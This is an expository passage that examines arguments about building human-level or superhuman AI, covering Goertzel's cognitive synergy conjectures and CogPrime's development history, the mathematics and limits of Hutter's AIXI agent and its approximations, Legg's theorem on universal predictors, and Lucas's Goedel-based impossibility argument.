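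$$\text{stuck} = 1 - \max_P \,\left( g_P \; c_P \; e_P \; d_P \right)$$

Here $P$ is any pattern that the process might bring about in the network, such as a belief about whether Bob will return. The value $g_P$ is how well the system achieves its goals, on average, in the near futures that contain the pattern, and $c_P$ is the confidence in that average. The value $e_P$ is the process's estimate of the probability that it can produce the pattern with the resources it has, and $d_P$ is the confidence in that estimate. If all four are 0.9 for the best available pattern, the product is 0.66 and the process is stuck to degree 0.34. If $e_P$ is only 0.1 and the other three are still 0.9, the process is stuck to degree 0.93.

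The formula doesn't quite match the verbal definition, which requires a state significantly better than the present one. $g_P$ measures how good the future state is, whether or not it is an improvement. Suppose a system already achieves its goals to degree 0.9 and can be certain only of staying there. By the formula it is stuck to degree 0.1, but by the verbal definition it is completely stuck, because it has no better state to move to. This flaw can be fixed, but it has to be fixed before anyone can measure synergy.

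Goertzel then says that two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. He measures this by how often it happens across the system's actual and possible states. The condition identifies situations where one process might help the other, but it doesn't require that any help occurs. A chess program and a translation program would easily meet it, since each can proceed in situations where the other is stuck, yet neither can use the other's work.

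He deals with this problem through two conjectures. One is that processes with high synergy can cheaply translate many of each other's intermediate results, while remaining different enough not to fail in the same situations. The other includes an inequality about cost. Write $A$ for a process that is struggling with a problem and $B$ for one that might help. The conjecture is that often

$$\text{cost}(A \to B) + \text{cost}(B \text{ solves it}) + \text{cost}(B \to A) \;\ll\; \text{cost}(A \text{ solves it})$$

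where the arrows stand for translating the problem into the other process's terms and translating the answer back, and $\ll$ means "is much less than". In Goertzel's example, a system believes that Bob is nice and wants to conclude that Bob is helpful. It could reach the conclusion by logical inference alone. Or it could translate what it knows into a problem for evolutionary learning, let that process find the answer, and translate the result back into logic.

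In an invented example, inference might take 300 seconds, evolutionary learning 10, and each translation between them 5. Switching to evolutionary learning and back would then take 20 seconds, far less than inference. If each translation took 150 seconds, the detour would take 310 and there would be no synergy, even though evolutionary learning was still thirty times as fast as inference. So the claim depends as much on the translations as on the quality of the components, and translation time can't be inferred from how a component performs on its own.

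Goertzel proves neither conjecture. He expects that interesting theorems can be found near the conjecture about translation, and says that much more investigation is needed. Even a proof of both would leave two premises unsupported: that the savings continue as problems become harder, and that they are large enough to make human-level performance possible on affordable hardware. The inequality only compares two amounts of computation, so a virtual dog could satisfy it on every problem it faced without becoming more intelligent.

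Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, still holds that high general intelligence on limited resources relies heavily on cognitive synergy. The theorems he names among the paper's key points show how programmers can approximate certain learning and reasoning algorithms as orderly passes over a network like the AtomSpace. These results may make a system easier to build and faster to run, but they don't establish how intelligent it will be. Goertzel acknowledges that nobody yet has a theory that can guide AGI design as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of flying machines.

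### Testing a design before it is finished

Experiments might show how the components will behave together, even if theory can't yet predict it. Goertzel had some evidence about the parts. He reports that MOSES was dramatically more effective than genetic programming, an older way of evolving programs, on relevant classes of problems, though he wanted more tests on difficult ones. In 2007 and 2008, his team used a version of OpenCog to control dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behaviour through imitation and reward, answered simple questions and explored without being told to. He didn't claim that they were nearly as intelligent as real dogs.

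But he thought such results revealed little about the complete design. Until nearly all of the system is built and integrated, he wrote, "it's hard to do any meaningful test of the system". Instead he offered a story in which a teacher asks a robot to use blocks to build something she hasn't seen before. After a few false starts, the robot shows her a structure with four wheels, a chassis, a torso, arms and a head. When she asks what it is, the robot says it's a car man.

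Goertzel assigns a component to each stage of the story. ECAN directs attention to memories of building with blocks. A concept-blending process joins "car" and "man", MOSES learns how to build an arm, and PLN infers that a tall, thin structure may fall over. The simulation engine lets the robot try designs before it touches a block. This exercise helps a designer because it can reveal a missing component. For example, it would reveal a gap if nothing in the design could judge whether an object would be new to the teacher.

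However, the story can't show that any component will do its job. Goertzel writes that action selection "must tell it when to continue building the same structure" and when to start another. This is a requirement, and it leaves open how the software will meet it. The blending process also produces many ideas that the robot discards. The storyteller already knows that "car man" is the one to keep, but a real robot would have to recognise that for itself. And since the story doesn't include how many false starts the robot will make, how long it will take or what computer it will need, no experimental result could contradict it.

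Goertzel also expects that a team whose system could handle this conversation would be "not that far" from adult human-level intelligence, because all the basic components and interactions would be in place. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal, when the path may contain an obstacle that the early success did nothing to overcome.

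Combinatorial explosion is that sort of obstacle. In the earlier example, guidance that cut the options at each step from ten to five made a ten-step problem easy. On a twenty-step problem, the same guidance leaves about 95 trillion chains, nearly ten thousand times as many as the ten-step problem had without guidance. Synergy could solve every problem in a team's demonstration, and the method could still be useless on problems twice as long. Observing synergy "only in simple cases" is therefore weak evidence for the claim that Goertzel needs.

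His scale for measuring progress has a similar weakness. He lists fourteen areas of competence for a preschool robot, from perception to building things, and suggests that doing well in half of them would be very substantial progress and doing well in 90 percent would be "almost there". The scale is reasonable only if the remaining areas are about as hard as the others. The Dartmouth organisers did not know which of their tasks would take decades, and a robot's designers may not know either.

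Early results can still have value despite Dreyfus's objection. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from small models in a wind tunnel because they had an equation that connected the models to the aircraft. No such equation connects the virtual dogs to a scientist, so anyone who thinks the dogs are a tenth of the way there is guessing.

Goertzel is probably right that nobody can test the whole mind before the team builds it, but cognitive synergy, as he defines it, can exist between just two processes, so researchers can test it much earlier. They could give PLN and MOSES a set of problems about preschool visitors and run each process alone, then both together, with the same total computing time. They could then make the problems steadily longer and record how fast the computation needed to solve them rises in each condition. If the combination did no better than the processes alone,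 or if its advantage disappeared on longer problems, claim 3 would be in serious doubt. If the advantage grew, the team would have evidence for the premise that currently has the least support.

The same approach works for several other claims. A team can compare a system that has several kinds of memory with one that stores everything in the same way, or start one system with language software and let another learn language from experience. Claim 9, on which the conclusion depends most, is harder to test because it concerns what emerges from the complete system.

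### How many of the claims can be wrong

Goertzel says that not all of his arguments need to be completely correct for the project to succeed. He thinks that if the design has significant shortcomings but gets a good part of the way, the results will probably suggest how to fix it, and that the software is flexible enough to allow changes.

The reply makes a large difference to the probabilities. Suppose that each of the fourteen claims has a 90 percent chance of being true and that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the rest. The probability that all of them hold is

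$$0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$$

The probability that at most two fail is the sum of the probabilities of no failures, exactly one and exactly two:

$$0.9^{14} + 14(0.1)(0.9)^{13} + 91(0.1)^2(0.9)^{12} \approx 0.23 + 0.36 + 0.26 \approx 0.84$$

In this sum, 14 is the number of claims that could fail alone, and 91 is the number of pairs that could fail together. The rounded terms add to 0.85, but the exact total is 0.842. A reader who allows up to two mistakes should therefore be more than three times as confident as one who allows none.

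The 90 percent figure is invented, and the number of claims is somewhat arbitrary too. Claim 10 contains nine separate technical choices. If each counts as a claim, there are 22 claims, and the probability that all of them hold falls to about 0.10. But the system could reach human level even if claims 13 and 14 were false, because they concern its ethics and its later self-improvement. Without those two, the probability that the other twelve all hold is 0.28.

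The claims also probably aren't independent, because they all draw on one researcher's picture of how minds work. If that picture is wrong, several of them are likely to fail together. Suppose the picture has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and each claim has a 98 percent chance of being true if it is and a 58 percent chance if it isn't. Each claim still has a 90 percent chance overall. But the probability that all fourteen hold rises from 0.23 to 0.60, because they now tend to succeed together, while the probability that at most two fail drops slightly, from 0.84 to 0.80. If the picture is unsound, about six claims will fail on average, so an argument that can tolerate two failures isn't much safer.

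It matters even more which claims fail. If existing language software turns out to be a poor starting point, the team can try another way of teaching language. If there is no useful synergy, Goertzel himself expects the central processes to be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. A better calculation therefore treats some claims as essential. If claims 1, 3 and 9 must all hold, and at most two of the other eleven may fail, the probability is

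$$0.9^3 \times 0.91 \approx 0.66$$

where 0.91 is the chance that no more than two of the eleven fail. This still gives synergy a 90 percent chance. A reader who has seen no proof of it and only simple demonstrations might prefer 50 percent, which lowers the result to 0.37. Doubt about this one claim is enough to bring the answer below one half.

Flexibility also makes the design harder to test. If a team can replace any part that performs poorly, the claim under test gradually changes from "CogPrime will work" to "we will eventually find something that works". The second claim may well be more probable, but the fourteen claims no longer give it much support. A team can remain free to change the design and still be accountable if it records which claims it has abandoned and what replaced them.

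### From Webmind to Hyperon

The project's developers have had a long time to make such changes. Goertzel lists four systems in his practical work: Webmind (1997 to 2001), the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001 to 2008), OpenCog (2008 to 2021), and then a new version called OpenCog Hyperon. Webmind's developers wanted a program that could hold a conversation and read all the data on the internet. Parts of each system had practical uses in narrow applications. Goertzel says the experiments related to AGI were meant more to understand the problem than to achieve impressive practical results.

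His progress reports show how long construction took. In 2010 he estimated that perhaps 40 percent of the design had been implemented. The 2012 overview still described the implementation as partial. By 2018 he had renamed the design PrimeAGI, and his team was still building it on top of OpenCog. In April 2021 he was working out what knowledge representation and programming language Hyperon should have, which are among the earliest decisions in building any such system. He also acknowledged that nobody, himself included, had yet built a human-level AGI.

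This history counts against one of Goertzel's expectations, though it doesn't refute his conditional claim about a completed CogPrime. In 2012 he wrote that human-level AGI required no scientific breakthrough, but "merely" a sustained effort over some years by a moderate-sized team with an adequate design. If his team never had the money and staff he asked for in 2010, the delay is weak evidence about whether a well-funded group would have finished. But a change of platform after thirteen years suggests that the difficulty wasn't only a shortage of programmers to carry out a settled plan.

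In his 2021 work, Goertzel also reported a growing suspicion that logic-based AI would reach its "practical prime" within five years, through systems that combine logic with neural networks. The five years ended in April 2026, but the forecast is hard to judge because he didn't define "practical prime". An optimist could point to any successful program that pairs a neural network with a proof checker, and a sceptic could reply that the leading general-purpose systems are still mainly neural networks.

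The history of neural networks gives Goertzel a good reason for patience. He recalls that researchers had useful theory for decades but got only toy-scale, fairly unimpressive results until the supporting technology matured. Anyone who had judged the approach by those early results would have been badly wrong, and the same might be true of CogPrime.

A small neural network is a complete example of the design, and a larger one has more of the same parts, so researchers can fit a scaling law to small networks and use it to predict the loss of a larger one. By Goertzel's own account, though, a CogPrime system with 40 percent of its components may lack the interactions that are supposed to make the design work, so its performance, good or bad, is a poor guide to the finished system.

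A team could reduce this difference by building a very simple form of every component and connecting them all before improving any. The first version would probably do worse than the virtual dogs. But the team could then enlarge it in stages and measure, with the connections on and off, how each increase in size and computing time affected performance. With enough stages, the team could fit a curve to the benefit of synergy and predict the next result.

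## Checking an argument from a mathematical proof

Goertzel had a detailed design but no theorem to show that it would work. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), Marcus Hutter instead defined an agent that would be ideal with unlimited computing power, and then asked what he could prove about it. The approach is attractive, Goertzel and Monroe explain in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, because a very short program can produce a nearly optimal agent given near-infinite computing resources. They add that researchers still dispute how this mathematics bears on real-world intelligence.

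A developer could turn the mathematics into an engineering argument like this:

1. Mathematicians have proved that a certain general agent is optimal.
2. Our system approximates that agent.
3. Therefore our system, once we improve the approximation enough, will surpass people.

Checking it means finding out what "optimal" means in the proof, and how much of the proof still applies to the approximation.

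### Predicting with every possible program

Hutter's agent builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a number sequence to show that data alone can't determine a prediction. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and it gives 58 for $k = 5$. People choose 10 because "add two" is the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor.

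Solomonoff made the preference exact by measuring simplicity as the length of a computer program. He used a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. Before seeing any data, his method gives a string of bits $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the machine, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 30-bit one. To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that go on to print 0 with the total weight of those that print 1.

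This method needs remarkably little data. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, and $\xi_t$ for the probability that the method gave to the bit that actually came at step $t$. For any sequence that a program can print, Hutter derives the bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\xi_t)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2 \cdot K$$

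If the shortest program has 100 bits, the sum can't exceed about 35. Every time the method gives the right bit a probability below one half, the sum grows by more than 0.25, so this can happen at most 138 times, even if the sequence never ends. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences with a random element, provided a program can compute the probabilities.

### From prediction to action

A predictor only watches, while an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Hutter used the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter called his ideal agent AIXI. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its rule for choosing an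 action at step $t$ in one line:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $m$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and $q$ is a program that might be running the environment. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting to all programs that would have produced everything the agent has seen so far and would go on to produce one particular future. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima mean that, for each possible action, AIXI averages over what might happen next, assumes that it will then choose its best action, and continues this way to the end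 of its horizon.

### A score for every agent

To call an agent optimal, one needs a scale. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of $\mu$, and the formula gives simpler environments more weight.

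Suppose there were only three environments. The first rewards an agent for pressing the same button repeatedly, the second rewards it for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
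| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.325, more than 300 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

They don't know where a person would rank. They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some machine-learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Nobody can calculate a person's exact score, because $K$ is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes an approximate test. Without a human score, a developer can't use the measure to show that a system is superhuman.

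### What Hutter proved and what he expected

AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure, but Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score therefore shows that the two definitions agree, but it isn't evidence that either captures intelligence.

Hutter's result about learning is more substantial. In any computable environment, AIXI's predictions about the consequences of its actions converge on the truth, and the total error depends only on the environment's complexity. He also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

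The paper presents Hutter's main statement, that "we expect AIXI to be universally optimal", as a claim, not a theorem. He explains that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove", and illustrates the difficulty with two environments. In one, choosing 0 as the first action leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and choosing 1 leads to "heaven", with full reward for ever. In the other, the effects are reversed. No agent can know which environment it is in before it acts, so none can do well in both. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because a wrong guess doesn't change the rest of the sequence.

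In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI had been proved to converge to optimal performance wherever a general agent could do so. The underlying theorem, as Hutter described it in 2003, is more limited. One picks a class of environments, such as repeated games, and then builds an agent that considers only that class. If any agent can eventually do well throughout the class, this one will. The theorem gives a different agent for each class, and it doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, which includes the heaven and hell environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that Laurent Orseau had shown that AIXI fails to approach optimal behaviour in some computable environments.

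### What survives on a real computer

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to identify every program that reproduces the agent's history, including programs that run for a very long time before printing anything. Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether such a program will ever finish.

Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most time $t$ per cycle. It first searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for proofs that a particular program never overestimates the reward it will get. In each cycle, it then runs every program with such a proof. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, when programs are ranked by these estimates, AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent as any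 program it considers.

The computing time per cycle is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, then $2^l$ is about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. If $t$ is a millionth of a second, AIXI*tl* would need about $1.27 \times 10^{24}$ seconds, or 40 million billion years, to choose one action. A billion computers working in parallel would still need 40 million years. For programs of one kilobyte, which is tiny by modern standards, $2^l$ is about $10^{2408}$. The initial search for proofs would usually take far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

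In his original 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter wrote that the best imaginable result would be a version as fast as the programs it had to beat, but that such a version might not exist. He settled for one that is slower by a constant factor. This factor stays the same from cycle to cycle, but it doubles with every bit added to $l$.

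Hutter also concludes that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXI*tl* will too, apart from an "unfortunately very large" constant factor. The inference is sound, given suitable limits and a proof about that program's estimates, but it assumes that a superhuman program exists, so a developer who uses it to show that one exists is arguing in a circle.

The difference between learning from little data and computing quickly is central to Hutter's theory. He gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. A short program can describe how to decrypt the message, so AIXI needs very few interactions to learn the method. Running that program without the secret key requires finding the two prime factors of an enormous number, which takes an extremely long time, but AIXI's definition ignores computation time.

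Veness and colleagues built an agent that can run by replacing the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to carry out. If an agent has four possible actions and can receive ten different percepts (an observation and a reward), looking ahead just ten steps involves about $40^{10}$, or 10 million billion, sequences. Their agent samples promising futures instead of examining them all. Instead of considering every program, it uses context tree weighting, a method that predicts each bit from a limited number of preceding bits. The agent learned to play small games, including some with chance events or hidden information. This was an achievement because researchers hadn't known whether a practical algorithm could be based on AIXI.

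But most of the proof's scope doesn't carry over to the approximation. Veness and colleagues show that an agent that averages over many models will predict well if at least one of them is a good model of its environment. AIXI meets this condition in every computable world because it considers every program, but an agent whose models look back over a limited number of bits meets it only where those bits are enough to model the environment well. To reach step 3 of the engineering argument, a developer would need to prove how much of AIXI's score the approximation keeps, and a resemblance between the two algorithms doesn't prove this.

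### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take hundreds in a language without it. In the theory, the reference machine $U$ corresponds to the language.

The choice of universal machine does limited harm to prediction. One universal machine can imitate another using a translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the length of that program. This adds only a fixed amount to the bound on errors. But even a small change in complexity can decide which agent scores higher. In the earlier example with three environments, a machine with chess built in could give chess a complexity of 1 bit, Repeat 11 and Alternate 12. No complexity has changed by more than nine bits, but the chess specialist now scores 0.5 and the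 learner only about 0.0006.

Leike and Hutter proved that such reversals are possible in general. For any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, they construct a "dogmatic prior", a reference machine that gives a high weight to one particular world. That world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after a single departure from it. AIXI with this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some very small reward from doing so. It never finds out that a departure would not really end its rewards, because it would have to depart to learn that. For example, if the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will keep to it, although tossing a coin would be right about half the time.

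On any version of the Legg–Hutter measure, some version of AIXI scores close to the minimum, and any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some version of the measure. Pareto optimality distinguishes agents even less, because every agent is Pareto optimal. For every agent, there is a computable environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes a rival for doing otherwise. Hutter correctly proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always presses the same button. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the problem to the bounded version, AIXI*tl*, with a prior that prevents it from taking any action.

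Rejecting these machines as contrived and choosing a natural one instead requires a criterion for what counts as natural. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the machine with the fewest internal states. Another idea is to require short translation programs to and from some standard machine. A dogmatic machine easily meets this requirement in one direction. If AIXI is to obey the policy whenever it expects more than 1 percent of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine can imitate the original one with only about 7 extra bits. The other direction is stricter because the translation program must include a description of the policy. But somebody still has to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from mathematics alone and found that his method had no solution. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry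 of Intelligence* (2023) still calls the choice "highly nontrivial".

In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) prefers to base the standard of simplicity on the world people live in, and proposes to call something simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of agents that have bodies. This standard may suit human-like intelligence better than one based on an arbitrary machine, but the ranking then depends on an empirical claim about which environments matter.

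Others change the agent instead. AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little, and Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that explores more. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable reward tends to zero whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it takes actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, where even a very low reward is the best available. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, which also adds exploration by having the agent pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act as if it were true.

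The claim that AIXI will do well with a sensible machine is a judgement about which machines are sensible, and the proof doesn't support it. A defender of AIXI might reasonably say that anybody is unlikely to choose a dogmatic machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural.

### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI is also separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. A real AI system runs on hardware that can lose power or break. In his 2003 paper, Hutter described a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stops for good before it has time to learn that it should have recharged.

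This assumption matters especially if the developer expects the system to improve itself. Nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy, so theorems about AIXI don't describe a system that rewrites its own code, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine.

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the world and use Solomonoff's method to predict actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. They test it on perhaps the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns this rule. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter note that their negative result assumes the worst possible sequence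 of actions, which joint AIXI might never produce. They leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, developed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It uses a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that lets an agent reason about a world containing agents as powerful as itself. A computer with unlimited time can approximate this oracle ever more closely. A related agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Reflective AIXI solves several of the problems that come from treating an agent as separate from its world, but it still assumes unlimited computation. They write that it isn't clear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

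### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short, computable algorithm can provably learn almost anything, even with unlimited computing time, memory and data. A developer might look for such an algorithm as an alternative to AIXI, which is incomputable, and AIXI*tl*, which is hopelessly slow.

Legg considers programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point, however late. A predictor is $n$-powerful if it learns every sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can generate.

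1. Every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. To generate the sequence, a program runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of its prediction. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
2. An $n$-powerful predictor exists for every $n$. Of all the programs with up to $n$ bits, some number $h$ will go on printing for ever. The predictor has the value of $h$ built in. Each time, it runs all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have printed enough bits, finds one whose output matches the data so far, and copies its next bit. The predictor needs only slightly more than $n$ bits, most of them to store $h$.
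3. No $n$-powerful predictor can be much shorter than $n$ bits. If one were, the program that contradicts it would also be shorter than $n$ bits. The predictor would then fail on a sequence that it is supposed to learn.
4. If $n$ is large enough, nobody can prove within a given formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference) that any particular predictor is $n$-powerful. Imagine a program that goes through every possible proof in the system until it finds such a proof, and then prints the predictor concerned. This search program needs a fixed number of bits to describe the formal system, and roughly $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$. It would thus be a very short description of an $n$-powerful predictor, which can't have one. So the search never succeeds, and the proof doesn't exist.

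Suppose, for illustration, that describing the formal system and the search takes 900 bits. For $n = 1{,}000$, the search program needs about 10 more bits to encode $n$, so it has about 910 bits and can't produce a predictor that requires 1,000. Legg estimates that the limit for reasonable formal systems is around 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence.

A proof that something exists may not show how to find it, as with the predictor in the second step. Nobody has a general method for calculating $h$, because that would require knowing which programs run for ever. For large $n$, the right predictor is one of the possible programs, but mathematicians can't identify which one.

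Legg proves that no short computable algorithm can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. He also shows that any formal system has a complexity limit beyond which it cannot prove that a particular complex algorithm does so. Legg extends both conclusions to reinforcement learners because they must predict the rewards their actions will bring. He infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

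The theorem doesn't rule out superhuman AI, because it concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, which no person can do either. Legg himself shows that the difficult sequences are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose first $n$ bits some program can generate in at most $2^n$ steps, once $n$ is large enough. No such program exists for the sequences that require a complex predictor. A machine could fail to learn any of those sequences and still do better science than any human.

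The result also does not rule out finding a powerful system by experiment, or proving something weaker about it, such as that it learns a narrower class of sequences. Even a short training program can produce a very complex predictor, because the predictor absorbs information from the training data.

### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Legg's short predictor for the easier sequences is impractical because it would have to carry out about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps by the hundredth bit. A predictor can exist without being possible to find or practical to run, and developers of neural networks sometimes confuse these properties too.

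Two mathematical results can seem to support the argument that thinking is a kind of computation, that a large enough network can perform any computation, and that a large enough network will therefore think. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if it has enough units. Other proofs, which usually assume unlimited memory or unlimited numerical precision, show that certain networks are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a program can.

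Both results concern what a network can represent. They establish that some setting of the parameters would produce the desired behaviour, or come very close to it. They do not establish whether training will find that setting, or whether it can do so with a practical amount of data.

A function can be easy to represent and still hard to find. In one puzzle, there are 50 switches, and a lamp lights up if an odd number of the switches in a secret group of 25 are on. A small network can represent this rule, and about 60 random examples are almost always enough to identify the group by solving simple equations. Yet the usual way of training networks generally fails, because even a guess that has most of the group right predicts the lamp no better than chance. The training program therefore gets almost no information about which way to adjust the parameters.

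In other cases the obstacle is data. Suppose that the correct answer to a problem depends on 30 yes-or-no facts and follows no pattern. A large enough network can be trained to store the answers, but only if its training data includes each of about a billion combinations. With 70 facts there are more than $10^{21}$ combinations, which no developer could collect. Real problems have patterns, so networks can learn from far fewer examples. The number they need for a particular ability depends on the patterns and the training method, and it can't be derived from universal approximation or Turing completeness.

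Developers can use a series of smaller models to estimate what the next model will learn, as they do when they fit scaling laws. The tasks that existing models have learned are much better evidence for this than a proof that some network could represent a solution to a task.

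## Checking a proof that superhuman AI is out of reach

Sceptics use theorems too. A proof that human-level AI is impossible would presumably rule out superhuman AI as well, without anyone having to build a system. There are precedents for such sweeping results. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the law of conservation of energy amounts to a prediction that every perpetual motion machine will fail, including those that nobody has designed yet.

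A reader can check an impossibility proof with three questions:

1. What exactly does it show to be impossible? If no machine can do a task perfectly, or in every conceivable situation, a machine may still do it better than people.
2. Do real AI systems meet its assumptions? A theorem about machines that never contradict themselves may not apply to one that often does.
3. Would it also rule out human intelligence? People exist, so any argument that implies they can't must contain a mistake.

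Legg's theorem about predictors is sound, but it concerns a task that people can't do either. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the limit they invoke. Some sceptics argue that no program can compute what minds do, others that no program can compute it fast enough or learn it from data. Others think the models are too simple to represent what minds do, or that attributing it to a program is a category error.

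### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by Kurt Gödel makes AI impossible. For any formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ that amounts to "There is no proof of $G$ in this system". If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove $G$, so what $G$ states is true. Lucas concluded that a person can recognise the truth of a machine's Gödel sentence but the machine itself can't.

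Gödel's theorem only prevents a consistent system from proving one kind of sentence by its own rules, so it doesn't rule out a machine that designs drugs, runs a company or proves other theorems better than anyone alive. Armstrong and colleagues note that Lucas puts no limit on what intelligent machines can do, so his conclusion is hard to test. They draw from his reasoning the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

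They also point out that Lucas tacitly assumes a real computer program is logically omniscient, able to prove at once everything that follows from its axioms. Neither programs nor people are like this. A language model makes statements it hasn't proved and sometimes contradicts itself. People also contradict themselves, and they go on reasoning without their logic collapsing completely.

Lucas also overestimates what people can know. A person can see only that $G$ is true *if* the system is consistent. Consistency may be easy to believe for a short list of axioms, but nobody could check it for a program as complicated as a mind, so nobody could be sure that the program's Gödel sentence was true.

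A similar sentence can be written about Lucas himself: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If he asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone else can say so without contradicting themselves. It would be absurd to conclude from this that Lucas isn't intelligent.

### No free lunch

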